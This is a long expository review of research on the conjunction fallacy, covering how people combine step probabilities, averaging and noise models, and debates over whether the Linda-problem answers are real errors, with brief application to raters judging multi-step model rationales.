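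The students made surprisingly little use of the numbers. In the third experiment, some of them saw 60 cases. Thirty had a high level of the first factor, and 26 of those also had a high level of the second, so the probability based on the data was about 87%. Other students saw only five cases, but the number of cases had no detectable effect. In the first experiment, the students' average answer was only 52% even for scenarios with no causal explanation. Individual students varied, though, and 57 of the 144 in that experiment rated the three causal explanations about equally.

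Bes and colleagues also varied where the third factor came in the chain. In a direct chain, the known factor caused the one that students had to judge, and the third factor came afterwards. In an indirect chain, the third factor came between the other two. This intermediate step reduced students' confidence in the outcome by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments that compared the two chains.

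A careful reasoner might also have given the lower answer. In the 60 cases, any two factors had the same level 87% of the time. Someone who took the diagram literally would assume that the first factor affects the last only through the middle one. The first and last factors would then match when both links held, about 75% of the time, or when both failed and the errors cancelled out, about 2% of the time. The total is 77%, ten points less than for a direct link. But the same calculation gives 77% for a common cause, so it can't explain why students rated a common cause lower than a chain.

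### When discovering a step lowers confidence

Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in the seven experiments of *Interpolating causal mechanisms*. Participants all saw the same data, which covered only a cause and its effect. Some then learned that the cause produced the effect directly, while others learned that it did so through an intermediate variable.

In all seven experiments, people judged the effect less probable given the cause when they knew about the intermediate variable. Stephan and colleagues call this the weakening effect, or the "paradox of knowing more".

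Suppose that 80 out of 100 people who take a drug recover, and researchers later discover that the drug works by lowering a particular hormone. The drug always worked that way, so the chance that someone who takes it will recover is still 80%. But a person might now think that the drug must lower the hormone and the lower hormone level must then lead to recovery, and that either step could fail. If they gave each step an 80% chance, and assumed that nobody recovered any other way, they would arrive at 64%. Their mistake would be to apply the figure for the whole process to each step. For the whole process to work 80% of the time, two equally reliable steps would each have to work about 89% of the time.

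Stephan and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. They think people often confuse discovering a mechanism that was always there with adding a new variable to a simpler system. A direct arrow in a causal diagram usually just means that nobody has drawn the steps in between. One could divide almost any causal link into smaller steps, and if each division lowered the probability, a well-understood drug would seem less effective than a poorly understood one with the same record.

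People may judge a causal chain differently when an intermediate step is a human decision. Nagel and Stephan, in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, studied causal relationships that work through someone's intentional action. In such cases people may accept each link but deny that the original cause explains the result. For example, when prices rise after a heatwave, they may say that the shopkeeper's greed explains the rise and the heatwave doesn't. This concerns what counts as an explanation, so it doesn't directly show that people would think the price rise less likely.

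### When to expect a gain or a loss

The weakening effect doesn't contradict the results on causal conjunctions, because the participants were answering different questions.

| Comparison | What people judged | Correct change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone or with a cause (Tversky and Kahneman) | Whether everything in the statement would happen | Lower or the same | Higher |
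| One cause or two for a known event (Ahn and colleagues) | Whether the causes explained the event | Lower or the same | Higher if they formed one mechanism |
| Direct or indirect link (Stephan and colleagues) | How likely the effect was, given the cause | None | Lower |

In the first two rows, the added cause is part of what people have to judge, and they give too little weight to the chance that it is false. In the third, the cause is known to be present, and the data already include every occasion when the intermediate step failed. People then seem to lower their belief in the outcome a second time to allow for those failures.

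I expect the direction of the change to depend largely on what the reader already believes. A step is likely to increase confidence if the reader couldn't see how the outcome would come about and the step supplies a plausible cause. The increase should be larger if the causal link is strong and the step joins the others in one story. Confidence is more likely to fall if the reader already accepts that the cause leads to the outcome and the new step only divides that link into parts. This is a hypothesis that reconciles the results, since none of these experiments varied the reader's prior belief and the type of step together.

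Applying this to a model's rationale is a further stretch, because a step in a derivation is a reason for a conclusion and need not be a cause of anything. But suppose a model claims that a hoop rolls down a slope more slowly than a solid ball. A rater who finds this puzzling may become more confident on reading that a larger share of the hoop's energy than of the ball's goes into spinning. A rater who has often watched the two race already believes the claim, and each step of a five-step derivation is a place where she might suspect an error.

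## How people combine the probabilities of several steps

Suppose the rater thinks each step of the five-step derivation has an 80% chance of being right if the steps before it are right. By the chain rule, the chance that all five are right is the product of these figures, about 33%. If the model adds a sixth step that she considers 95% certain, the average rises from 80% to 82.5%, while the product falls to about 31%. So if her impression of the whole derivation behaves like an average, the sixth step will make her more confident in it, even though it is now slightly more likely to contain an error.

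An estimate of 75% for all five steps would obey the conjunction rule but be more than twice the correct figure. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen, and found both overestimates like this and violations of the rule. Fewer than half consistently rated the combination no more likely than its least likely part. Those who did still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

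### Bets and repeated risks

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. For example, the chance of drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red is 50%. The chance of drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time, is 48%. Someone who thinks mostly about the 90% will prefer the seven draws, although they are the slightly worse bet.

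Bar-Hillel found that people's estimates of a compound event's probability stay too close to the probabilities of its components. People therefore overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. In the five-step derivation, each step has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 67%.

Risks that people run repeatedly have the same structure. A 1% annual risk, independent from year to year, becomes a 26% risk over 30 years, and someone whose estimate stays close to 1% will badly underestimate it.

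People can also err in the opposite direction if they add the probabilities. If each press of a button has a 1% chance of winning a prize, 100 presses give a 63% chance of at least one prize, but adding the chances gives 100%. *Evaluation of compound probabilities in sequential choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1982) refers to earlier experiments in which many people seemed to add when they should have multiplied. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran's own experiment, first published in 1971, simulated situations where success requires a correct choice at each of several stages, such as choosing the means of transport for each part of a journey. Later researchers cite it as evidence that people overestimate the chance of getting through every stage. Adding would greatly overestimate that chance when each stage is unlikely, since three stages at 10% add up to 30% but multiply to 0.1%. People can't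 be judging likely steps this way, though, because five steps at 80% would add up to 400%.

### How large the error is

Experimenters need events with known probabilities to measure the error. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used boxes of marbles. In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched draws from five boxes, in which between 20% and 95% of the marbles were solid-coloured and the rest were striped. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes at once.

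On average, the students' estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for one box and 17 or 18 points too high for two. Watching more draws made them better at ranking the pairs by likelihood, and the correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from .41 to .62. But they still overestimated the pairs by about as much as before. They judged single boxes fairly well, so their main difficulty was evidently combining the two probabilities.

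In a second experiment, 41 students did a similar task, and about half of them could see their own single-box estimates on the screen while they judged the pairs. These students still overestimated the pairs by an average of 8 points, compared with 20 points for the students who had to remember their estimates.

### Anchoring on a single step

Bar-Hillel's findings fit an explanation called anchoring, in which a person starts from a figure that comes easily to mind and doesn't move far enough away from it. One simple way to write this is

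estimate = anchor + k × (correct probability − anchor),

where k is between 0 and 1. If the rater starts from 80% and moves halfway to the correct 33%, she ends up at 56%. If she is judging the chance of at least one error, she starts from 20%, moves halfway to 67% and ends up at 44%. The formula therefore predicts both of Bar-Hillel's results. It only describes where people end up, since someone who could work out the correct figure wouldn't need an anchor.

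The weakness of anchoring is that it doesn't specify the anchor. If the rater still starts from 80% after the sixth step, her estimate falls by less than a point, but if she starts from the new step's 95%, it rises to 63%. For the forecasts with an added cause, Tversky and Kahneman took the anchor to be the probability of the effect given the cause.

### Averaging the steps

Another possibility is that people take an average. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, propose that they use a "configural weighted average", which gives more weight to the less likely event. For two events, where A is the less likely, the formula is

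estimate of "A and B" = β × P(A) + (1 − β) × P(B),

with β between 0.5 and 1. In the marble experiments, Nilsson and colleagues set β at 0.8, which had worked well in earlier studies. For steps at 80% and 95%, the formula gives 83%, while the product is 76%.

The formula covers only two events, but one can extend it by combining each new step with the running estimate. Five steps at 80% each then give an estimate of 80%, which a sixth step would raise to 83% if its probability were 95%, or lower to 64% if it were 60%. A rater who judges this way should therefore gain confidence when a new step seems more reliable than the derivation so far, and lose confidence only when it seems less reliable.

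People may average because it takes less effort than multiplying. They can take most of the smaller number and add a little of the larger one, without exact arithmetic. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) point to a large body of evidence that people tend to combine information by adding when they must consider it piece by piece with limited memory. The marble experiments support this explanation. The weighted average predicted estimates better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their numbers. Some people seem to know they should multiply and do so when the task is easy enough.

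Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) predicted that, if multiplying is the problem, people should do better with probabilities expressed as logarithms, which let them add instead. One could measure each step by how many times it halves the chance of success. A step at 80% counts as 0.32 of a halving, so five add up to 1.6, and a sixth at 95% adds another 0.07. On this scale, every uncertain step visibly adds to the total. Nilsson and colleagues count the 2011 study among the evidence that simplifying the calculation helps more than teaching people which calculation to use.

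Averaging may also be a reasonable approximation when people know the separate probabilities only roughly. Sundh and Denrell report in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that the weighted average of two rough estimates correlates better with the true probability of both events than their product does. A high correlation means the average ranks pairs of events in roughly the right order, even though it makes them all seem too likely. Averaging wouldn't help much in comparing a three-step derivation with a ten-step one, because an average doesn't account for the number of steps.

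### Counting with an unreliable memory

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, argue that people's reasoning basically follows probability theory but is subject to random error. In their model, a person estimates how likely something is by recalling past cases and counting those in which it happened. Occasionally the person misclassifies a case. If P is the true probability and d is the chance of misclassifying a case, then

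average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d.

These mistakes pull estimates towards 50%. When an event is rare, many more cases lack it than have it, so the person wrongly counts more cases than they wrongly leave out.

Costello and Watts also assume that people misclassify combinations more often than single events, because a combination requires two decisions. To estimate the error rates, they used two experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson in which people looked at sets of coloured shapes. The participants judged how likely a random shape was to have one property, such as being red, or two, such as being red and square. The best-fitting error rates were 5% for one property and 9% for two.

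Suppose the rater remembers 100 derivations like the five-step one, of which 33 were entirely right. With an error rate of 9%, she correctly counts 30 of those as right and mistakenly counts 6 of the other 67, so her estimate is 36%. Her average estimate will stay below 50% as long as she classifies most cases correctly.

The shape data nearly contradict this limit. When the true probability of two properties was 40%, the average estimates were 50% and 51%, while the fitted model gave 42%. The excess over 50% is small enough to be chance, but the model clearly explains only part of the overestimate.

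For the five-step derivation and its sixth step, the estimates would be:

| How the rater judges the whole | Five steps at 80% | With a sixth at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplication | 32.8% | 31.1% |
| Anchoring on 80% and moving halfway | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Simple average | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Weighted average, extended to more steps | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Counting with a 9% error rate | 35.9% | 34.5% |

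The last row assumes that the sixth step doesn't make derivations harder to classify. If the sixth step raised the error rate by about 4 points, as a second property did for the shapes, the estimate would stay at about 36%.

### Comparing averaging with noise

The results of a 1996 experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon, which Costello and Watts reanalyse, can be used to compare the two models. Participants judged 29 pairs of statements from ten scenarios, one of them about Linda. Some pairs combined two likely statements, some two unlikely ones, and some one of each. The table gives averages for each type of pair. The weighted averages come from applying the formula, with β = 0.8, to participants' average estimates for the separate statements.

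| Statements in the pair | Participants' estimate for both | Weighted average | Noise simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 34% | 34% | 25% |
| Both unlikely | 12% | 19% | 16% |

The weighted average is very accurate in the first two rows, especially for pairs like "feminist" and "bank teller", where one part is likely and the other isn't. The comparison puts the noise model at a slight disadvantage, because Costello and Watts chose its settings to match how often people made conjunction errors, not how high their estimates were.

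But the weighted average predicts people's estimates poorly when both statements are unlikely. In one case, participants on average rated the separate statements 24% and 17% likely, and both together 8%. A weighted average of 24% and 17% can't be lower than 17%, so people must sometimes recognize that two unlikely things are even less likely to happen together.

Averaging also predicts too many errors. The weighted average of two different probabilities is always above the lower one, so a person who averaged exactly would break the conjunction rule every time. Nilsson and colleagues' model therefore includes random variation, which sometimes pushes the estimate for the combination below that of its less likely part. But Costello and Watts point out that if the variation is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, people should still make the error at least half the time. Among Fisk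 and Pidgeon's unlikely pairs, participants judged the combination more probable than one of its parts only 30% of the time, and in the example above only 7% of the time.

The noise simulation matches these rates much better. It gives 57% for mixed pairs, 32% for likely pairs and 31% for unlikely ones, compared with 61%, 37% and 30% in the experiment. However, Costello and Watts adjusted the true probability of each combination, within a range of about 15 percentage points, to get the best match. They accept that the match shows only that their model can reproduce the results, not that it predicted them.

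The noise model was more successful at predicting people's estimates about the weather. If people's estimates follow probability theory on average, then P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). When 83 people estimated the probabilities of various kinds of weather in Ireland, the two sums differed by less than one percentage point on average. Weighted averaging predicts this too, because an estimate of "A or B" that is closer to the probability of the likelier event can balance an estimate of "A and B" that is closer to that of the less likely one. But the noise model also predicts the sign of any small difference, based on whether P(A) and P(B) add up to more than 100%, and it was right for 19 of 24 pairs.

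The marble experiments provide the best evidence against the idea that random mistakes cause conjunction errors. If they did, people with the most erratic estimates should make the most errors. In the first experiment, Nilsson and colleagues found almost no correlation between how erratic people's estimates were and how many conjunction errors they made. In the last round of the second experiment, six of the 20 students who could see their numbers made the error on more than 90% of the pairs, and these six gave the most consistent answers of all.

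Costello and Watts could reply that a person who recalls many cases would give consistent estimates that are still too high, since the misclassified cases would shift them by about the same amount each time. But the required error rates seem implausible. In two of the boxes, 40% and 65% of the marbles were coloured, so the chance of drawing a coloured marble from both was 26%. If a student misclassified 5% of single draws, their average estimate for the first box would be 41%. For their average estimate for the pair to exceed 41%, they would have to misclassify more than 31% of pairs.

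### Conjunctions that seem likelier than both parts

Tversky and Kahneman had already objected in 1983 that averaging can't explain why nearly half of their students ranked the runner's combined outcome above both of its parts. They allowed that it could explain some errors, particularly when people receive the probabilities as numbers.

Such double violations are less common in other experiments. They made up 9% of the judgements in Fisk and Pidgeon's study. In *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, a study of the Linda problem, they made up 16.7% on average, with a range of 7.1% to 31.7%.

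The random variation in Nilsson and colleagues' model can explain some of these cases. If two parts have nearly the same probability, their average is close to both, and a small fluctuation can raise it above both. In Fisk and Pidgeon's data, double violations were more common for likely pairs (19%) than for mixed pairs (3%), whose parts were much further apart in probability. But the rate was 5% for unlikely pairs, even though their parts were about as close together as those of likely pairs.

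Random variation also doesn't easily explain the runner case. If people's estimates of the combination and both parts had the same average and varied equally, the combination would get the highest estimate only a third of the time. The rate could approach a half only if estimates of the combination varied far more than the others. Double violations in general are also hard to explain with the noise model, since Costello and Watts's simulation produced them only 1.5% of the time.

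Tversky and Kahneman's second objection was that a formula that uses only the probabilities of the parts can give the same answer for combinations that are not equally likely. For example, a student is more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics than in the top half in mathematics and the bottom half in physics. Each part has a probability of 50%, so such a formula must give both combinations the same answer. This rules out both a simple average and multiplying 50% by 50%. The chain rule avoids the problem because it uses the probability of doing well in physics *given* that the student does well in mathematics.

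Nilsson and colleagues tested only independent events, but they see no reason why people should combine related events differently. They note that people typically break the conjunction rule 40% to 60% of the time with either kind. That doesn't explain why errors about Mr. F. fell by half when the added claim was about an unrelated man's age. The noise model predicts a fall. When age and heart attacks are related, more of the men who have had heart attacks are over 55, so the true probability of both claims is closer to that of a heart attack alone. A smaller mistake can then reverse their order.

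Averaging may therefore be only part of the explanation. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number skills affect probability judgements, suggests that people also use inductive confirmation, meaning how strongly the evidence supports a claim. For example, Linda's description strongly supports "feminist", even if it leaves "bank teller" improbable. An average of the two probabilities leaves out this relation between the evidence and the added detail.

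### What happens with more steps

Most of these experiments used pairs of events, so applying them to a five-step derivation takes some extrapolation. A variation on Tversky and Kahneman's die problem is closer to that case. They asked 59 people to choose between betting on RGRRR and betting on RGRRRG, with the same mostly green die. The second sequence is the first with a green roll added at the end, so it can't be more likely to appear, but 63% preferred it.

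This result follows the same pattern as the sixth-step example. A green roll has a probability of 67% and a red one 33%, so the extra green raises the average probability per roll from 40% to 44%, but it cuts the chance that the whole sequence comes up on any particular set of rolls by a third. Tversky and Kahneman again explain the preference by representativeness, but the experiment can't distinguish representativeness from averaging, because both explanations depend on the proportion of green rolls.

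Legal cases differ in how many separate elements the prosecution or claimant must prove. People who read detailed descriptions of such cases responded to the strength of the evidence but gave equivalent answers whether there were two elements or four. If each element had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all were true would be 64% with two elements and 41% with four.

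## Whether the judgement is a real error

Critics of the Linda problem doubt that most participants made the mistake that representativeness, averaging and noise are meant to explain. They argue that people read the question differently from the experimenters, or drew sensible conclusions from its wording, and then answered reasonably. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) points out that judging "A and B" more probable than A is a fallacy only if "probable" has its technical meaning and A means the same thing in both statements.

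### Reading "bank teller" as "not a feminist"

If a host offers "coffee, or coffee with milk", guests take plain "coffee" to mean black coffee. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may likewise take the shorter statement to mean that Linda is not a feminist. The two options then don't overlap, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply. Her description also makes it reasonable to think a feminist bank teller more likely than a non-feminist one.

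Tversky and Kahneman had considered this reading and thought people might adopt it because choosing between a statement and a special case of it seems too trivial to take literally. Rating how likely each statement is doesn't seem trivial in the same way, so they had another 119 students do that on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" averaged 3.5 and the conjunction 5.6, and 82% of the students rated the conjunction higher.

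They then reworded the shorter statement to call Linda a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. This time 57% of 75 students rated the conjunction higher, and only 16% rated it lower. The fall from 82% suggests that some people had misread the original, but mentioning feminism may also have made the shorter statement seem more likely. When separate groups rated the statements, the average ratings were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for the conjunction. The first two describe the same women, so merely mentioning a fitting detail seems to have raised the rating.

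Another 58 students chose the more convincing of two arguments. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of those. The second was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Although the first argument makes clear that "bank teller" includes feminist bank tellers, 65% preferred the second.

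Tversky and Kahneman also checked how people had understood the medical and tennis problems. They had told the physicians that a patient could have more than one of the listed symptoms. Of the 62 physicians they questioned afterwards, 60 said they had taken a symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms rather than the only one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 24 physicians their own violations of the conjunction rule, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

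For the tennis problem, 56 students were given possible results of Borg's match, written as sequences of sets won and lost, and marked which of the four outcomes each result was consistent with. Nearly all of them counted a match that Borg won after losing the first set as a case of "Borg will lose the first set", so they hadn't taken that outcome to mean that he would also lose the match. This check is weaker than the one with the physicians, because these students had not ranked the outcomes, and sorting results one by one may encourage a literal reading.

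*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews several later studies of Linda that give the critics more support. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people who had done the problem what they had taken "bank teller" to mean. Of the 32 who had violated the rule, 16 chose the reading that left open whether Linda was a feminist, so by this standard 26% of the 61 had made a real error. That figure may be too low, since people who have just given an answer may pick the reading that justifies it. Macdonald and Gilhooly reduced violations from 75% to 21% by writing that Linda "may or may not be" active in the feminist movement, but they also changed the question to what would be true of her in ten years.

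A more direct solution is to add "bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list. People then have little reason to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists, because the list would contain the same option twice. When Morier and Borgida added this option, the fallacy rate barely changed for Linda, from 80% to 77%, but fell from 77% to 49% for Bill. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review chapter, cites two later studies that used the same method, in which the fallacy was less frequent than in the original experiments but still common. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves estimate that between 20% and 50% of participants misread the shorter statement, so many violations must have another explanation.

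### What people mean by "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own explanation is that participants don't read "probable" in its mathematical sense. In ordinary language the word can also mean plausible, credible or reasonable to expect. They think people assume that whatever the experimenter tells them is relevant, a principle of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, and choose a meaning that fits. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, Linda's description is irrelevant to the comparison, because "bank teller" can't be less probable than "feminist bank teller" whatever she is like. Participants who assume that the description matters will therefore look for another meaning.

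To find out what people had understood, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom violated the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the problem to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word for "probability". Only seven of their 39 paraphrases of the word were mathematical. Twelve of the 15 who had violated the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase, while two of the other three gave at least one.

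These results show that people don't usually explain "probability" in mathematical terms, but they don't show that the violations were reasonable. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is also possible that she is a bank teller. A person who can't use the word "probability" may settle for a rough synonym without meaning anything different.

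A second experiment, with 90 students in Salzburg, tested the role of relevance. If people reinterpret "probable" to make use of the description, they should have less need to reinterpret the word once they have used the description for something else. Some of the students therefore rated how typical Linda was of each class before ranking the same statements by probability.

| | Probability question only | Typicality question first |
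|---|---|---|
| Without thinking aloud | 88% violated the rule | 59% |
| Thinking aloud | 82% | 27% |

Asking about typicality clearly helped, though Hertwig and Gigerenzer couldn't explain why it helped so much more when students were thinking aloud. Sixteen students in the most successful group ranked the conjunction lowest. In the recordings, five of them mentioned that one class includes the other, but seven thought that no one could be both a bank teller and a feminist. The answers of those seven are consistent with the conjunction rule but don't show that they applied it.

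If the word is the problem, telling people that the question is statistical should also help. Donovan and Epstein did this, and also warned participants not to let extraneous information distract them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that the rate of violations was about 30 percentage points below the usual 87%. They count the drop as evidence for their view, while Donovan and Epstein concluded that conversational rules could not explain the difficulty of the problem. Both have a point, since the instruction removed about a third of the violations and left the rest.

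Tversky and Kahneman's 64 social science graduate students, who had all taken several statistics courses, did better still, with only 36% rating the conjunction higher on the nine-point scale. They may have understood the rule better, or they may have recognized a statistics question. Interviews with other participants suggest that both matter. Most untrained people noticed that one statement included the other but didn't see why that should settle the question, and one explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

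Experimenters can avoid the word "probable" by offering a bet, which pays only if the event happens, however plausible it sounds. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the conjunction, well below the 85% who had called it more probable but still a majority. Sides and colleagues combined bets with unambiguous conjunctions and found that betting did not make the fallacy less frequent.

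Bets can be ambiguous too. In the die problem, most students bet on GRGRRR although RGRRR was more likely to appear. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite Macdonald's suggestion that students might have thought only the number of each colour mattered, not the order. On that reading GRGRRR was the better bet, because two greens and four reds come up in 8.2% of sets of six rolls, while one green and four reds come up in 4.1% of sets of five. But the students had read that they would win if their chosen *sequence* appeared on successive rolls, so most of them seem unlikely to have understood the bet this way.

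### What people mean by "and"

"And" doesn't always mean that two things are both true of the same case. "Tom invited friends and colleagues to his party" means he invited people from both groups, whether or not anyone belonged to both. People might also take "heart attack and over 55" as a question about what proportion of men over 55 have had heart attacks. That conditional probability can easily be higher than the overall rate of heart attacks.

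Tversky and Kahneman tested the conditional reading with the health survey. Participants who had committed the fallacy estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what percentage of men *over 55* had had a heart attack, gave an average estimate of 59%. The first group would presumably have given a similar figure if they had been answering the conditional question.

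In *The conjunction fallacy* (2004), Tentori, Bonini and Osherson ran two experiments to test whether these misunderstandings could explain the usual answers. They included the option "A and not B" and checked whether participants thought the "and" statement implied both of its parts. The fallacy remained common. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson had people bet on future events and reminded them that a bet on a conjunction paid only if both events happened. Participants still often committed the fallacy.

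These bets are the best evidence that people make a real error. Someone who prefers a bet on two events to a bet on one of them, at the same stakes, can't gain anything by it and may lose. This is true whatever they take "probable" to mean, and the reminder makes it hard to misunderstand "and".

The argument about "and" continued in 2008, when Hertwig, Benz and Krauss again attributed many supposed fallacies to reasonable interpretations of the word. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the same procedure to check how people had understood the word, and their two new experiments contradicted the earlier results. According to the review chapter, misreadings somewhat inflated the original rates, but a suitable and carefully worded problem can still produce the fallacy in more than half of judgements.

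### Giving the more useful answer

People may also prefer the longer statement because it would be more useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than a forecast of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful to the person who asked. Tversky and Kahneman propose that a speaker who isn't certain of the truth might follow a "maxim of value" and choose the message with the highest expected value, which they define as the information it would give if true, weighted by the probability that it is true.

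Suppose "feminist bank teller" is three times as informative about Linda as "bank teller" and 60% as probable. Its expected value is then 1.8 times as high, which would make it the better answer to "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", even though it is less likely to be true.

Tversky and Kahneman doubt that a preference for informative statements fully explains the fallacy. They think it unlikely that participants took an instruction to rank statements by probability as one to rank them by informational value. People also commit the fallacy when they estimate numbers or choose bets, where they aren't trying to convey a useful message. But Tversky and Kahneman accept that the preference could make it harder for people to see that the conjunction rule applies.

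Raters often have to say which of two answers they *prefer*. A rater may have good reason to prefer a detailed solution to a bare answer, since she can learn more from it. She makes a mistake only if she treats her preference as evidence that the detailed solution is more likely to be right.

### Judging support instead of probability

Another explanation is that people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which is called inductive confirmation, instead of how probable the claim is. Evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if it makes h more probable, so that P(h given e) is greater than P(h), and disconfirms h if it makes h less probable. The simplest of several measures of the strength of confirmation is P(h given e) minus P(h).

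Confirmation doesn't have to follow the conjunction rule. Suppose that, before reading about Linda, a person thinks there is a 2% chance that she is a bank teller and that 10% of bank tellers are active feminists. The chance that she is both is 0.2%. After reading the description, the person lowers the chance that she is a bank teller to 1%, but now thinks there is a 60% chance that she is an active feminist if she is a bank teller. The chance that she is both rises to 0.6%, so the description confirms the conjunction while lowering the probability that she is a bank teller.

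| | Before the description | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 points |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.2% | 0.6% | +0.4 points |

The description supports "feminist bank teller" and counts against "bank teller", but "bank teller" is still more probable. Someone who reported the last column as if it were a probability would commit the fallacy.

In most conjunction problems, the added detail is both probable and well supported, so either could cause the error. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, separated them in four experiments. In one, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and then chose the most probable of three statements:

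- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants thought the degree supported "gives music lessons" more strongly than "owns an umbrella", but thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella. If people averaged the probabilities of the two parts, the umbrella should have produced more errors. But of the participants who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons. In another problem, M. was Swiss and the added details were that M. could ski or had a driving licence. Skiing was less probable but better supported, and it accounted for 79% of the errors.

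This is strong evidence that a high probability is not enough to make a detail persuasive. It doesn't show that probability has no effect, because someone who thought both conjunctions more probable than the single statement could pick only the one they favoured. The detail about music lessons is also more informative about O. than the one about an umbrella, so some participants may have chosen it for that reason.

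Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, found less support for this explanation. They asked 80 students and staff at an English university to estimate probabilities for five scenarios, including Linda, Bill and the violinist, and to rate how strongly the evidence supported each claim. People who rated the support for the added detail as stronger also thought that detail more probable. But their ratings weren't significantly related to their estimates for the conjunction or to how often they committed the fallacy. This casts doubt on the idea that stronger support produces more errors. It doesn't contradict the comparison between music lessons and umbrellas, because the evidence supported the added detail in all five scenarios.

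Confirmation only partly defends the participants. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, think that sound judgements of confirmation typically lie behind the fallacious answers. People may be better at judging support than probability. The review chapter describes a study in which students at University College London judged, for example, how far learning that a student was male supported the claim that he owned a games console. The researchers compared the answers with a survey of 200 students. Judgements of support were more accurate than judgements of probability, and more consistent when participants repeated the task a week or so later. The support judgements also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgements. So a person may judge support well and still be wrong to give that judgement as an answer about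 probability, especially if they bet on it.

### Detail as a sign that the speaker knows

All these defences treat the statements as options on a questionnaire. In ordinary life, statements come from people, and a detailed statement may show that the speaker knows what they are talking about. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, note that we get much of what we think we know from other people's testimony, and that people are sensitive to the characteristics of its source.

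Suppose 200 witnesses each saw a different car drive away from a robbery. Half had a clear view and always describe the car correctly. Of these, 60 give a detailed description, such as "a red estate with a broken tail light", and 40 mention only the colour. The other 100 are guessing. Ten of them give a detailed description, and 90 mention only a colour. Guessers get the colour right 30% of the time and a whole detailed description right 10% of the time.

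Of the 70 detailed descriptions, 60 come from witnesses with a clear view. The other ten are guesses, one of which is entirely right by luck. A juror who hears a detailed description should therefore be 61/70, or 87%, confident in all of it. Of the 130 witnesses who mention only a colour, 40 have a clear view and 27 of the other 90 guess correctly, so a juror who hears one should be 67/130, or 52%, confident in the colour.

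If one group of jurors heard "red" and another heard the detailed description, the second group could reasonably be more confident in the description than the first group was in "red". An experimenter who compared the groups would record a conjunction error, although no juror had reasoned badly or broken the conjunction rule. A juror who heard the detailed description should be 90% confident in the colour alone, since three of the ten guessers get it right, and 87% confident in the whole description.

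In a 1989 study of simulated trials, Bell and Loftus found that trivial details in an eyewitness's testimony affected judgements of guilt even when the details had nothing to do with the culprit. Relying on such details would be sensible if people who remember trivial things also tend to remember faces, but a juror who has no evidence of that link may be giving them too much weight.

This defence is harder to apply when one person compares the two statements directly. The person then judges both on the same information, and anything that makes them trust the conjunction must make them trust its parts at least as much. Bovens and Hartmann try to get around this by treating each statement as a report from a different, partly reliable source. A conjunction from one source can then be more probable than an unlikely statement from another, as with the 87% and 52% in the example. Jarvstad and Hahn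 tested this proposal in *Unreliable sources and the conjunction fallacy* (2009) and again in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy*.

The comparison works only if people judge each statement as though they had heard only the matching report. A juror who has heard both witnesses, and believes that the car was a red estate, must also believe that it was red. In the Linda problem, participants see a list of eight possibilities, including "insurance salesperson" and "psychiatric social worker". Nobody claims that any of them is true, so the list doesn't look much like testimony, and the dice problem has no speaker at all. The review chapter adds that this proposal, like averaging, predicts more errors when the added detail is more probable, so the umbrella result counts against it too.

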